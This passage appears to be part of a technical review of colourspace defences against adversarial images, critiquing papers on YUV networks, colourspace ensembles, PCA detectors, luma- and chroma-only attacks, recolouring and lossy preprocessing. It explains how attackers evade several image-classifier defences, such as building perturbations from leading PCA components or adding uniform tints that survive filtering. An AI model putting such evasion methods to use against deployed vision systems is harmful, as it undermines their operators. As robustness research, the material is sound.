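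An attacker can also clean up a perturbation after making it. *Attack Type Agnostic Perceptual Enhancement of Adversarial Images* (2019) describes a method that converts adversarial noise to YUV, reduces its chroma and smooths it with a Gaussian filter. The resulting images look better and are closer to the originals in ℓ2 distance. So an attacker who leaves a strong colour tint in an adversarial image may have been able to avoid it. The researchers suggest training networks on YUV images and attacking them in YUV as future work, apparently unaware that Hendrycks and Gimpel had done both three years earlier.

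### Pooling the pixels and averaging two outputs

Hendrycks and Gimpel's other defence squares the input's pixel values, blurs the result and takes the square root before passing it to a network that they did not retrain. This is a form of pooling, which replaces a group of neighbouring values with a summary of them. They also averaged two softmax outputs, which are lists of class probabilities. With these changes, the mean ℓ2 distance of successful attacks rose by 39%, from 1.75 to 2.44.

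This is better evidence than the YUV pictures because it is a measurement and the attack must have taken the new steps into account. An attack on the bare network would have produced the same perturbations as before. Some of the increase is probably real, because blurring weakens fine-grained perturbations when the network's weights stay fixed, as they did here.

It is harder to tell how much of the increase is real. The attack stops at 50% confidence, and the average of two outputs reaches 50% only when their probabilities for the target label add up to 100%. If one output gives the label 20%, the other has to give it 80%, whereas an attack on a single network could have stopped at 50%. Higher confidence usually requires more distortion. In one experiment on a different defence, Carlini and Wagner found that high-confidence adversarial images needed 28% more distortion than low-confidence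 ones. If Hendrycks and Gimpel kept the 50% rule for the averaged output, part of the 39% increase may reflect a stricter confidence requirement.

The increase is also modest if the aim is to make perturbations visible. On a 32 × 32 colour image with values between 0 and 1, an ℓ2 distance of 1.75 spread evenly changes every value by about eight levels out of 255, and a distance of 2.44 changes it by about eleven. A percentage increase means little without the absolute size. Carlini and Wagner attacked a detector that raised the mean distance on CIFAR-10 by a similar 34%, but only from 0.169 to 0.227, and they could not distinguish the resulting images from the originals.

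Hendrycks and Gimpel do not report the network's accuracy on clean images with the pooling step. This omission matters because a classifier that responds little to changes in its input is hard to attack. For a program that labels every picture "bird", the distance required for a successful attack would be infinite. The network had learned to classify images with the fine detail that pooling removes, so pooling could plausibly have increased the required distance while lowering accuracy.

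### From colour conversion to detection

Hendrycks and Gimpel revised the paper in March 2017, dropping the YUV and squaring experiments and concentrating on detecting adversarial images instead. The removal doesn't refute either experiment, but readers who know only the revision will not learn that they once proposed a colour conversion.

Hendrycks and Gimpel's best detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds a set of perpendicular directions, called components, in a collection of images and ranks them by how much the images vary along each one. In photographs, the high-ranked components are mostly broad patterns of light and dark, and the low-ranked ones are fine patterns that contribute very little. Any image is a weighted sum of these components. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that adversarial images have abnormally large weights on the low-ranked ones, and their detector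 looks for these weights. They expected that an attacker trying to evade it would have to make the image less abnormal or fail. Like the YUV network, the detector was meant to force attackers to use a different and less convenient kind of perturbation.

Carlini and Wagner evaded ten detectors, including this one. They first reproduced the effect on MNIST, where natural and adversarial images had similar weights on the first components but very different weights on the last. The difference came from the border pixels. MNIST digits sit in the middle of a 28 × 28 grid, so the pixels around the edge are almost always exactly zero, and the last components are concentrated on those pixels. The last 74 of the 784 components account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training images. An ordinary attack makes some border pixels slightly positive, which the detector detects. On CIFAR-10, whose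 photographs fill the frame, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between natural and adversarial images.

Even on MNIST, an attacker who knows about the detector can avoid it. Let v₁, v₂ and so on be the components in order of rank, and let the attacker build the perturbation only from the first k:

δ = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ

The weight of the image on a later component vⱼ is its dot product with vⱼ. Since the components are perpendicular, δ has a dot product of zero with every later one, so adding δ leaves the later weights unchanged. A detector that examines only those weights therefore gives the adversarial image and the original the same score, apart from small differences due to rounding and keeping pixel values in range.

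The restriction could still have helped the defender if it had made adversarial images much harder to find. Carlini and Wagner tested this on a related defence by Bhagoji and colleagues, which gives the classifier only the first K components. They trained 26 fully connected networks, with K ranging from 9 to 784, and attacked each one. The hardest network to fool used 25 components, and fooling it took nearly three times as much distortion as fooling the network that used all 784.

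Even with the threefold gain, that network was easier to fool than almost any ordinary convolutional network, and it was less accurate than an ordinary one, which reached 99.5%. Carlini and Wagner then kept the architecture fixed and tested the projection on a convolutional network. They projected each image onto its leading components, converted it back into a picture and trained the network on the result. It was no more robust than one trained without the projection. The apparent benefit had depended on comparing fully connected networks with each other, and it disappeared with a better baseline. A YUV network likewise needs to be compared with an otherwise identical RGB network under an equally good attack.

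### Four colourspaces and a denoiser

In *Using an ensemble color space model to tackle adversarial examples*, Gowda and Yuan (2020) report the largest numbers for a colourspace defence. They describe colourspaces as unexplored in this context, to the best of their knowledge, although Hendrycks and Gimpel had proposed the YUV network four years earlier. Their argument differs from Hendrycks and Gimpel's. They had previously found that networks trained in different colourspaces pick up slightly different features, so they expected a combination to be harder to fool than any one network.

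Their system works as follows:

- A statistical denoiser treats the image as a clean picture with Gaussian noise added and estimates the clean picture from its wavelet coefficients, which describe detail at different scales.
- Four small DenseNets, a type of convolutional network, each receive the denoised image in a different colourspace: RGB, LAB, HSV or YUV. LAB is arranged, like CIELUV, to match perceived colour differences, and HSV records hue, saturation and brightness.
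- The system finds the part of the image where the last layer's features are densest, enlarges it to full size and runs it through the networks again.

Gowda and Yuan tested the system on a random subset of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and averaged the results over six runs. The table gives percentage accuracy under five attacks that they describe as white-box. DeepFool estimates the location of the nearest class boundary and moves the image towards it, and the Jacobian saliency attack changes a few influential pixels. The last two columns show the results after they trained the networks on images from the same attack.

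| Attack | ResNet-50 | Colourspace ensemble | ResNet-50 after training on the attack | Ensemble after training on the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign (one step) | 20.3 | 78.3 | 79.2 | 81.4 |
| Fast gradient sign (iterated) | 14.3 | 79.6 | 83.9 | 83.7 |
| DeepFool | 25.8 | 72.8 | 86.3 | 84.3 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 4.1 | 71.6 | 92.9 | 90.9 |
| Jacobian saliency | 25.5 | 72.9 | 91.3 | 90.8 |

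Gowda and Yuan summarise the first part of these results by calling their model "56.12 percent more robust". This figure is the average gap, in percentage points, between the ensemble and the best competing network under each attack. After training on the attacks, the ensemble is on average 1.08 points worse than the best competitor.

Several of the other figures suggest that the attacks did not work properly. If they had, the 71.6% accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack, against 4.1% for ResNet-50, would be a remarkable result.

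The gradient sign attacks seem not to have reduced the ensemble's accuracy. In two further tables, Gowda and Yuan report its accuracy on unaltered images as 78.3% and 79.6%, exactly its scores under the one-step and iterated white-box attacks respectively. The iterated attack harmed ResNet-50 more than the one-step attack did, even though its perturbations were smaller (0.04 against 0.05 on the distance scale they use), but the ensemble scored lower under the one-step attack. An attack with full knowledge of a system should do at least some harm, and taking many steps should usually do more than taking one.

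The grey-box results are even stranger. When the attacker was unaware of the defence, the ensemble classified one-step adversarial images more accurately (81.3%) than unaltered ones (79.6%). Chance could explain the 1.7-point gap, since its standard error would be about 1.8 points if each figure came from a separate sample of 1,000 images. But an attack with no detectable effect gives little information about how the system would perform against one that worked.

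A programming error is another possibility. Gowda and Yuan's printed formula for the one-step attack subtracts the sign of the gradient for the true label instead of adding it, which would lower the loss and help the classifier. This is probably only a misprint, because their formula for the iterated attack has a plus sign and ResNet-50's accuracy did fall to 20.3% under the one-step attack. But that drop doesn't rule out an error in the grey-box test, where they attacked only the ensemble themselves and appear to have used other researchers' published figures for the competing defences.

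The results after training on the attacks also look odd. Both networks score more than 90% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, about 11 points above the ensemble's accuracy on unaltered images in the other tables. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept only 46% accuracy on a much easier task. Perhaps Gowda and Yuan generated the adversarial images once, from the original networks, and did not attack the retrained ones afresh. A network can learn to recognise the traces that one attack leaves, which would give high scores without making new adversarial images harder to find.

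There are at least three places in the system where an attack could lose its gradient:

- Wavelet denoisers of this kind usually shrink every coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount and set the small ones to exactly zero. With a threshold of 5, coefficients of 3 and 4 both become 0, so the gradient there is zero. A coefficient of 20 becomes 15 and one of 21 becomes 16, so a perturbation in the large coefficients passes through intact.
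- Hue is an angle that has no defined value for grey and changes abruptly near it. The RGB colour (101, 100, 100) has a hue of 0°, which is red, and (100, 101, 100) has a hue of 120°, which is green. A change of one level in two channels moves the hue a third of the way round the colour wheel.
- The choice of which region to enlarge jumps from one place to another, so it has no useful gradient either.

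Gowda and Yuan do not explain how their attacks passed gradients through the denoiser or the other two steps. If the attack treated the denoised image as a fixed input, or stopped at the zero gradients, it would have failed much as the table suggests. Athalye and colleagues had published workarounds for such steps in 2018.

Hue's sensitivity also works against the defence. Converting to YUV changes a perturbation by a limited factor, but converting to HSV can turn an invisible change in a nearly grey region into the largest possible jump in one input channel. An attacker who targeted grey areas might fool the HSV network more easily than the RGB one. The other three networks in the ensemble might outvote the HSV network, but Gowda and Yuan don't report how the networks performed individually.

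They also give no results with the denoiser removed, or with four RGB networks in place of the four colourspaces. So even if the 71.6% were a sound measurement, we could not tell how much of it came from colour. Ensembles of ordinary networks are somewhat harder to fool than single ones, and a denoiser alone will remove some perturbations if the attacker did not account for it.

The distances in the table are also hard to interpret. Gowda and Yuan list an "L2" of 0.02 for the Carlini–Wagner attack without giving its units or saying whether it was a limit or an average. On a 224 × 224 image, an ordinary ℓ2 distance of 0.02 is about a hundredth of a brightness level per colour value, which rounding would erase. The figure is more likely a fraction of the image's own ℓ2 norm, as in the work of Guo and colleagues. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest perturbation that works, so without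 a limit it normally succeeds on nearly every image. If 0.02 was only an average, a survival rate of 71.6% would mean that the attack had not worked properly.

### Enlarging perturbations on purpose

Wang, Wu and Zheng (2024), in *Defense against adversarial attacks based on color space transformation*, accept that no defence can eliminate adversarial images and set two goals instead. Their colourspace transformation should shift the boundaries between classes so that existing adversarial images stop working, and it should force attackers who make new ones for the defended network to use perturbations large enough for a person to see. They state in the abstract that experiments on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet show the method is effective, but the abstract contains no accuracies, perturbation sizes or attack names.

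Stopping existing adversarial images is fairly easy, because retraining a network on different inputs usually shifts its decision boundaries enough that some of these images no longer fool it. This offers little protection, because an attacker with access to the new network can make new images.

Forcing attackers to make larger perturbations would be a real achievement if the perturbations were measured on the original RGB image. Each test image that the network classifies correctly has a smallest perturbation that changes the answer. If a defence makes these smallest perturbations larger, fewer of them fit within a given budget, and robust accuracy at that budget rises. A defence that makes perturbations visible by enlarging them should therefore also do well in an ordinary test at a fixed RGB budget. If it doesn't, the perturbations probably looked larger because the attack was inefficient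 or because of the units used to measure them.

The visibility of a perturbation depends on more than its size, so a defence could in principle work by shifting perturbations of the same size into colours or places where people notice them more. Testing this would require human viewers who didn't know which images came from which network, and Hendrycks and Gimpel's example pictures can't replace such a test.

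Wang, Wu and Zheng describe their method as the first defence, to their knowledge, that relies on amplifying adversarial perturbations. Hendrycks and Gimpel had much the same aim in 2016, but they had no transformation designed for it and removed the relevant experiments from the later version of their paper.

### Colour conversion in 2025 and 2026

Recent work includes a test of the most drastic colour conversion possible, which is to discard the colour. Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026), in *Dithering Defense*, mainly study a different transformation, but they include greyscale conversion among their comparisons. They used DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, without retraining it, and allowed each colour value to change by up to 3/255. The attacker knew the network but not the transformation. On a photograph classification task, greyscale conversion cost almost nothing in clean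 accuracy, which was 94.4% against 94.9% with no transformation. Under attack, it was nearly useless:

| Attack (50 steps each) | Accuracy with no defence | Accuracy with greyscale conversion |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.0% | 6.6% |
| Iterated gradient sign with momentum | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Structure Invariant Attack | 0.4% | 2.0% |

The Structure Invariant Attack applies random changes to blocks of the image while it computes the gradient, so that the perturbation will survive preprocessing.

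These results are informative because the attacker didn't try to get round the conversion. Carlini and Wagner call this the weakest threat model and point out that a defence that fails against an attacker unaware of it will also fail against one who knows about it. The failure is unsurprising, because when an attack changes red, green and blue by ε each, some of the perturbation always survives conversion to grey, and often most of it does. With the usual luma weights, the grey value changes by ε when all three channels move the same way, by 0.77ε when only blue moves the opposite way, by 0.40ε when only red does, and by 0.17ε when only green does.

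Greyscale conversion helped a little more with PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about images. Under PGD, its accuracy on yes-or-no questions was 89.0% with the conversion and 82.4% without it. On open-ended questions, the figures were 56.8% and 51.8%. But without an attack, the conversion lowered accuracy on open-ended questions from 77.1% to 64.4%, perhaps because some answers depend on colour.

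The greyscale experiment doesn't directly test a reversible conversion such as YUV, which discards no information. A network trained on YUV images could differ from an RGB network in ways that converting images to greyscale before a fixed network cannot reproduce. The result does count against the simpler idea that the attack is in the colour channels and that removing them will stop it.

*Channel Attention for Fire and Smoke Detection* (2025) offers weaker evidence from an applied setting. The fast gradient sign method cut a network's accuracy at classifying images as fire, smoke or neither from 95% to 41%. Maps of the image regions that influenced its decisions showed similar disruption across the colourspaces tested. These maps indicate robustness only indirectly, and comparing accuracy across colourspaces at the same RGB perturbation budget would have been more useful.

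Other researchers now use the same colourspace to build attacks. Fan, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and transferable reversible adversarial attacks utilizing YUV color space*, study adversarial images from which an authorised user can recover the original exactly.

No independent group appears to have published an adaptive attack on any of the colourspace defences described here: the YUV network, the ensemble of Gowda and Yuan, or the transformation of Wang, Wu and Zheng. The closest tests are of JPEG compression, which ordinarily converts the image to YCbCr before discarding any information. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 reduced the robust accuracy of JPEG preprocessing to nearly zero. A YUV network would be easier to test than JPEG because the conversion is a single matrix multiplication, whose gradient an attacker can compute exactly.

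## Where perturbations lie in colourspace, and attacks that work in other colourspaces

The colourspace defences assume that it matters which channels a perturbation occupies. To locate ordinary perturbations, Pestana and colleagues attacked three standard ImageNet classifiers on 5,000 photographs, converted each original and its adversarial version to YCbCr, and computed the ℓ2 distance in each channel. Luma changed more than either chroma channel in every photograph. For the one-step gradient sign attack on ResNet50 with a budget of 0.01, the average distances were 6.40 in Y, 4.24 in Cb and 4.20 in Cr. PGD gave a similar pattern (6.50, 4.40 and 4.52). In RGB, the three channels changed by almost equal amounts.

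Pestana and colleagues attribute this to luma carrying most of an image's shape and texture, which ImageNet networks rely on more than colour. A more mundane explanation is that the conversion formulas turn equal RGB noise into mostly luma. Their RGB and YCbCr distances are on different scales, so only the three YCbCr figures can be compared.

If the noise is independent across the RGB channels and has standard deviation σ in each, the luma weights give Y a standard deviation of √(0.299² + 0.587² + 0.114²)·σ, or 0.67σ. The same calculation gives 0.62σ for Cb and 0.66σ for Cr. Independent noise would therefore change Cb 93% as much as Y, and Cr 98% as much. The measured figure for ResNet50 is about 66% for both, so the conversion alone explains only a small part of the gap between luma and chroma.

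The rest requires the RGB channels to move together. If each pair of channels has correlation ρ, the variances are

Y: (0.447 + 0.553ρ)σ²

Cb: 0.388(1 − ρ)σ²

Cr: 0.432(1 − ρ)σ²

and the measured ratios correspond to a ρ of about one third. For the gradient sign attack, this means that two channels of the same pixel move in the same direction about two-thirds of the time, instead of half. About 56% of the perturbation's squared length then lies along the grey axis, compared with 33% for independent noise. So the attacks do favour brightness, but only moderately. The estimate is also rough, given the unexplained way the YCbCr distances grow with the budget.

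### A defence that cleans only luma

Pestana and colleagues built a defence, ResUpNet, on this finding. It converts an image to YCbCr, adds random noise to the luma and rebuilds the luma with a network that also uses features a second network extracts from the full RGB image. It then joins the rebuilt luma to the original chroma and converts the result back to RGB. They trained it on images attacked with the gradient sign method or PGD at budgets of up to 0.05. It did better than BaRT, a defence that applies a random series of transformations, at budgets of 0.01 and 0.02, but the results at 0.04 were mixed.

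They made the adversarial images using the classifiers alone, then passed the images through ResUpNet. They call the attacks white-box, but the attacker doesn't know about the preprocessor, so the setting is grey-box in the narrow sense. They don't describe an attack that computes gradients through ResUpNet, although this is possible because it consists of ordinary network layers.

The choice of test images may also have inflated the defence's score. ResUpNet was trained on 40,000 of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, and the test images came from the same 50,000. Unless Pestana and colleagues drew them only from the remaining 10,000, they tested the defence partly on images ResUpNet had been trained to restore.

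An attacker who knows how ResUpNet works can also perturb only the chroma channels, Cb and Cr, which ResUpNet passes to the classifier unchanged. Whether this is a serious weakness depends on how much chroma perturbations alone can reduce the classifier's accuracy.

### An attack that changes only luma

If ordinary perturbations mostly change luma, an attacker might do better by changing only luma. At each small step of their luma-only attack, Pestana and colleagues compute an RGB perturbation, convert the perturbed image to YCbCr, keep the new luma and restore the original chroma. The table shows the percentage of successful attacks on ResNet50.

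| Budget | Gradient sign (one step) | PGD | PGD, luma only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 70.5 | 63.0 | 78.6 |
| 0.005 | 86.8 | 84.1 | 99.0 |
| 0.01 | 90.9 | 90.6 | 100.0 |

The ordinary PGD attack in this comparison must have missed many adversarial images. A luma-only change moves red, green and blue equally, so the ordinary attack could make it too, and a perfect ordinary attack would succeed at least as often. The large gain therefore can't mean that luma-only perturbations are inherently stronger.

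Other figures in the paper confirm that the multi-step attack was weak. It did worse than the one-step attack at every budget in the table, although taking more steps should help. In a separate test on the same 5,000 images, PGD with a budget of 0.01 reduced ResNet50's accuracy to 0.0%, a success rate of 100% rather than 90.6%. The comparison still suggests that searching in luma is efficient when the attack is poorly tuned.

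Better evidence comes from attacks that already succeed. *Attack Type Agnostic Perceptual Enhancement of Adversarial Images* describes a method that shrinks the chroma noise, fades all the noise towards the edges of the picture and then strengthens the attack to compensate. At the same success rate, this reduced the RGB ℓ2 distance by 22% on average, with reductions from 6% to 41% over three attacks and three networks. However, removing all the chroma noise was never the best setting. Keeping between 20% and 80% of it worked best in eight of the nine combinations of attack and network, and keeping all of it worked best in the ninth.

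Sielmann (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defense based on JPEG Coefficients*, judged attacks by their success relative to how visible the change was, and estimated visibility with computed measures of perceived distance. By this standard, luma-only perturbations did better than perturbations spread over all channels, partly because grey noise is usually less noticeable than coloured noise.

### Recolouring an image with a single function

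The attacks described so far change each pixel separately. Laidlaw and Feizi look for one function that maps each colour to a new one and apply it to the whole image. If the function turns a certain red slightly orange, every pixel of that red changes the same way. This mostly preserves edges and shading, so larger changes can go unnoticed.

In the CIELUV version, the attack defines the function on a grid of 16 × 32 × 32 colours and interpolates between grid points for all other colours. PGD adjusts the new colour at each grid point to make the classifier fail. A limit on each channel keeps the new colours close to the old ones, and a penalty makes the function less likely to move similar colours in different directions.

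The CIELUV attack reduced the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, which received RGB images, from 92.2% to 3.0%. An RGB version reduced it to 5.9%. In an example image, the RGB version left bright green patches, while the CIELUV version looked more natural. An attacker can use a different colourspace from the defender because the attack can convert the image back before submitting it.

Laidlaw and Feizi also tried other colourspaces, using fewer attack steps. Accuracy fell to 4.4% with CIELUV, 8.2% with RGB, 2.6% with YPbPr and 2.1% with an approximation to HSV. These figures can't be used to rank the colourspaces, since the same numerical limit allows different colour changes in each. They approximated HSV because the true conversion is hard to differentiate. A similar approximation could supply gradients for the HSV network in Gowda and Yuan's ensemble.

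Recolouring does the most damage when combined with ordinary perturbations. A network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, kept 53.6% accuracy against per-pixel changes of up to 8/255 and 59.2% against recolouring, but only 22.0% when the attacker could use both. Networks that Laidlaw and Feizi trained on greyscale images were no safer. Their accuracy fell to 4.1% under recolouring alone, because the recolouring function can change brightness as well as colour.

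### Moving colour and leaving brightness alone

In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift*, Aydin, Sen and colleagues (2021) tested an attack that changes only chroma. It converts the image to YUV, leaves Y unchanged and gives each pixel the chroma values of a nearby point, chosen using gradients. If the point lies between pixels, the attack blends the chroma values of the four pixels around it. A stricter version limits each shift to less than one pixel horizontally and vertically.

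The attack exploits the eye's poor colour resolution. A pixel just inside the edge of a red car may take some colour from the grey road beside it, but its brightness stays the same, so the edge still looks sharp.

The attack fooled a CIFAR-10 network on 98.1% of images, or 88.8% in the stricter version. On larger photographs from a 2017 competition, where the attack had to produce a chosen wrong label, the rates were 96.1% and 86.8%. These figures exclude images with little colour, which made up 1,467 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 97 of the 1,000 photographs. If the attack had failed on all of them, the 98.1% would fall to 84% and the 96.1% to 87%.

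In *Adversarial Image Generation by Spatial Transformation in Perceptual Colorspaces*, Aydin and Temizel (2023) later attacked all 1,000 photographs, including the colourless ones. They obtained the chosen wrong label for 95.0% of the photographs by moving Cb and Cr, and for 95.7% by moving the colour channels of CIELAB. Moving all three RGB channels succeeded every time. The chroma attacks failed mainly on images with little colour or large areas of uniform colour, where moving the colour changes almost nothing. About 3% of the photographs were completely grey and had no colour to move.

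Pestana and colleagues measured where ordinary attacks put their perturbations, but an attacker can put them elsewhere. On most colour photographs, perturbing only luma or only chroma is enough to fool an undefended network, so a defence that cleans only luma would miss attacks confined to chroma.

Aydin and colleagues also tested whether people could see the changes. They showed 77 participants an original photograph beside an identical copy, a chroma-shifted version or a version with all channels shifted together. Participants had unlimited time to decide whether the second picture was the same or slightly distorted. They answered "same" for 87.0% of the identical copies, 77.5% of the chroma-shifted images and 50.5% of the images with all channels shifted.

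Participants saw distortions even in identical pictures, so the right baseline for the chroma-shifted images is 87.0%, not 100%. Chroma shifting raised the share of "distorted" answers by only about ten percentage points, even though participants could compare each image with the original. The study used just ten photographs, so the exact figures could be quite different for other images.

This makes it less likely that a defence can force perturbations to become visible. Shifting an image's colour by one pixel can change some RGB values by far more than eight levels, and most people still miss it. A defence could therefore make every successful perturbation larger in RGB and still leave many of them hard to see. These experiments attacked networks trained on RGB images, so they don't measure how a YUV network would respond. But a YUV network receives chroma directly in two of its three channels,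 and there is no obvious reason for it to be less sensitive to a chroma shift.

### A uniform tint that survives preprocessing

The simplest colour attack adds the same three numbers to every pixel. In *Rethinking the Design of Backdoor Triggers and Adversarial Perturbations*, Jiang, Li and colleagues search for a damaging shift without gradients, using the probabilities the classifier returns for images the attacker submits. The search starts with 200 random shifts and updates them over 20 rounds, using 4,000 queries per image. In each round, every shift moves towards its own best value so far and the best value found across all 200.

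They compared this attack with others on ImageNet photographs under four kinds of preprocessing. Super-resolution uses a neural network to rebuild the image in finer detail. Diffusion denoising adds random noise, then uses a generative model to remove it. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Preprocessing | PGD | Uniform colour shift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 96.5 |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 91.6 | 95.5 |
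| Super-resolution | 81.7 | 93.8 |
| Median filter, 3 × 3 | 83.1 | 93.4 |
| Diffusion denoising | 65.9 | 94.0 |

Median filters, blurs and JPEG compression don't stop a uniform shift. A median filter replaces each value with the median of its neighbourhood. If all nine values in a 3×3 neighbourhood rise by a, the median also rises by a. A blur has the same effect. JPEG stores the average of each block separately from its detail, and a uniform shift changes only the average. Apart from rounding and clipping at black and white, all three steps preserve the attacker's tint just as they would preserve a tint from the original lighting.

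One weakness of the attack is that the tints can be strong. Jiang and colleagues allow a root-mean-square difference of up to 0.1, or about 25 levels out of 255, although their two further limits on similarity may rule out some shifts of that size. They argue that the results look natural to someone who hasn't seen the original, but they support this with computed similarity scores and example pictures, not human ratings. Looking natural is also a different standard from invisibility, because a person can notice that a photograph looks slightly warm without suspecting an attack.

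Much of the effect comes from the network's general sensitivity to colour, since even a randomly chosen shift had a 68.9% success rate on ImageNet. The network also mislabelled 29% of unaltered images, and if Jiang and colleagues counted those as successes, the rates in the table overstate the attack's effect.

The most effective countermeasure they tried was to convert the image to grey and have another network guess the colours. When that network was trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 97.6% to 8.2%. However, recolouring has no obvious way to undo a change in brightness. Jiang and colleagues fooled a classifier on MNIST's grey digits 85.8% of the time by shifting brightness alone. An attacker who expected the recolouring could concentrate on brightness and might do much better than 8.2%.

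### The same pictures with different pixel values

All these attacks target a classifier that has already been trained. Ding and colleagues altered the images before training and asked how robust a network could become on each version. They trained new networks with and without adversarial training, and applied the perturbation budget to the altered images.

For MNIST, they smoothed the digits by averaging neighbouring pixels and then keeping the brighter of the original and averaged values, which gives each stroke a grey border. In another version, they rounded every pixel to black or white. For CIFAR-10, they varied the saturation level. A level of 2 leaves the image unchanged, lower levels pull values towards mid-grey, and an infinite level makes every value 0 or 1. The table gives percentage accuracies at budgets of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

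| Images | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Robust, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, black and white only | 98.5 | 98.9 | 98.1 |
| MNIST, original | 99.3 | 99.2 | 95.1 |
| MNIST, most smoothed | 99.0 | 97.9 | 83.1 |
| CIFAR-10, saturation 1 | 93.8 | 77.5 | 33.0 |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0 | 85.4 | 43.2 |
| CIFAR-10, saturation 4 | 93.8 | 80.4 | 64.0 |
| CIFAR-10, infinite saturation | 80.3 | 80.0 | 79.7 |

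An ordinarily trained network classifies the smoothed digits as accurately as the originals, but smoothing lowers the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network by 12 points. On CIFAR-10, setting the saturation level to 4 lowers the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network by about one point and raises the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained one by 21. Each comparison uses the same pictures, labels and training method, so the results are good evidence that the way an image is represented affects how robust adversarial training makes a network.

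The two extreme versions are simple to explain, unlike the intermediate ones. If every value is 0 or 1 and the attacker can change it by at most 0.3, rounding to the nearer of the two restores the original exactly. A network that learns to round its input is therefore as accurate on attacked images as on clean ones. The last row is very close to this, with 80.0% clean and 79.7% robust accuracy.

Rounding could also be a preprocessing step, applied after the attacker has changed the image. For MNIST it might still work fairly well, because most pixels in the original digits are close to black or white and a change of 0.3 can't push them past the midpoint. CIFAR-10 photographs contain many intermediate values, so rounding would enlarge some perturbations.

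Too little training data may also explain some of the difference between versions. On the original CIFAR-10 images, the adversarially trained network was robust on 90.3% of its training images but only 43.2% of the test images. As Ding and colleagues increased the training data, robust accuracy on the test images was still rising when they reached the full training set, so more data could narrow the gap between representations.

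They did not test colourspace conversion, so the results don't show whether YUV helps as a defence. A direct test would adversarially train matched RGB and YUV networks and apply every attack, in both training and testing, to the RGB image before conversion. If the YUV network were consistently more robust at the same RGB perturbation budget, that would be evidence that the conversion helps training find a more robust classifier.

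## Fixed lossy transformations tested by adaptive attackers

No independent group appears to have attacked a colourspace defence adaptively, but several groups have attacked preprocessors that discard information. The best-studied are bit-depth reduction, JPEG compression, total variation minimisation, image quilting and thermometer encoding. All five did well against attackers who were unaware of them or used unsuitable attacks, but lost almost all of that robustness once attackers took the transformation into account. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists the first four as ways of obfuscating gradients.

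### How each transformation alters an image

In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) reduce a colour value between 0 and 1 to b bits by multiplying it by 2ᵇ − 1, rounding to the nearest whole number and dividing by 2ᵇ − 1. They reason that people can recognise pictures with far fewer than 256 levels per channel, so the extra levels mainly give an attacker more ways to alter the image. This is largely right for MNIST's digits, which are nearly black and white.

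Rounding protects photographs much less. On a 0–255 scale, rounding to 3 bits leaves levels about 36 apart. If an attacker raises every pixel value by 8, about 22% of evenly spread values cross a rounding boundary, but each of those jumps by 36, so the average rise is still about 8. A linear classifier would respond about as strongly as it would without rounding.

Xu and colleagues rounded CIFAR-10 images to 4 bits and tested this defence against attackers who were unaware of it. The network correctly classified 84% of images from a Carlini–Wagner attack, but only 21% from the one-step gradient sign attack and 29% from an iterated version. This is likely partly because the Carlini–Wagner attack keeps its perturbation as small as it can, so the small changes made by rounding can be enough to undo the misclassification.

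JPEG compression divides each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and uses the discrete cosine transform to rewrite each block as a weighted sum of 64 wave patterns, from a flat patch to a fine chessboard. The encoder divides each weight by a step size from a table and rounds the result, and the decoder multiplies the rounded number by the same step size. In the usual luma table at quality 75, the steps range from 5 to 61 and are largest for fine patterns. Random noise of eight levels per pixel changes a typical weight by about 8. Rounding removes most of this noise from the fine patterns, where an ordinary photograph has weights near zero and the steps are large. But if an attacker shifts the whole block by eight levels, the shift survives because it changes the flat pattern's weight by 64, which is eight steps.

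In total variation minimisation, Guo and colleagues keep a random half of the colour values and look for a new image z that matches them while varying as little as possible. If M is 1 for the values they keep and 0 for the rest, z minimises

‖M ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + 0.03 · TV(z)

where TV(z) measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. In its simplest form, TV adds up the absolute differences. A row with the values 100, 108, 100, 108 has a variation of 24, and flattening it to 104 removes all of that at little cost in accuracy. A row that climbs from 50 to 200 has a variation of 150 whether it climbs in one jump or gradually, so the method has no reason to blur a strong edge. Guo and colleagues expected it to remove perturbations because these tend to be small and localised. It is also slow, since the system has to solve this problem for every image.

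Image quilting replaces all the original pixels with similar patches from a library of clean photographs, cutting overlapping patches along the least visible seam. The attacker's pixel values never reach the classifier, but they still influence which patches the program chooses. A 224 × 224 image fits about 2,000 patches even without overlaps, and the library holds a million candidates for each position.

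Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of digits, one per threshold, and sets a digit to 1 if the value exceeds its threshold. With ten levels, 0.61 and 0.69 both become 1111110000, but 0.71 becomes 1111111000. Buckman, Roy and colleagues proposed the method in *Thermometer Encoding* to break the near-linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial images. In an ordinary first layer, a filter's response to a colour value rises or falls at a constant rate. After thermometer encoding, each digit has its own weight, so the response can rise, fall or stay flat from one threshold to the next.

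### Results against attackers unaware of the transformation

Guo and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 that classified 76% of clean ImageNet images correctly. Most of their numerical results use perturbations whose L2 norm averages 6% of the image's, so pixels in an image with a root-mean-square value of 100 would typically change by six levels.

The first tests used narrow grey-box attacks, which targeted the classifier without the transformations. Random crops, applied to the adversarial images before classification, restored the unchanged ResNet-50's accuracy to 40–60%, while total variation minimisation or quilting restored it to 30–40%.

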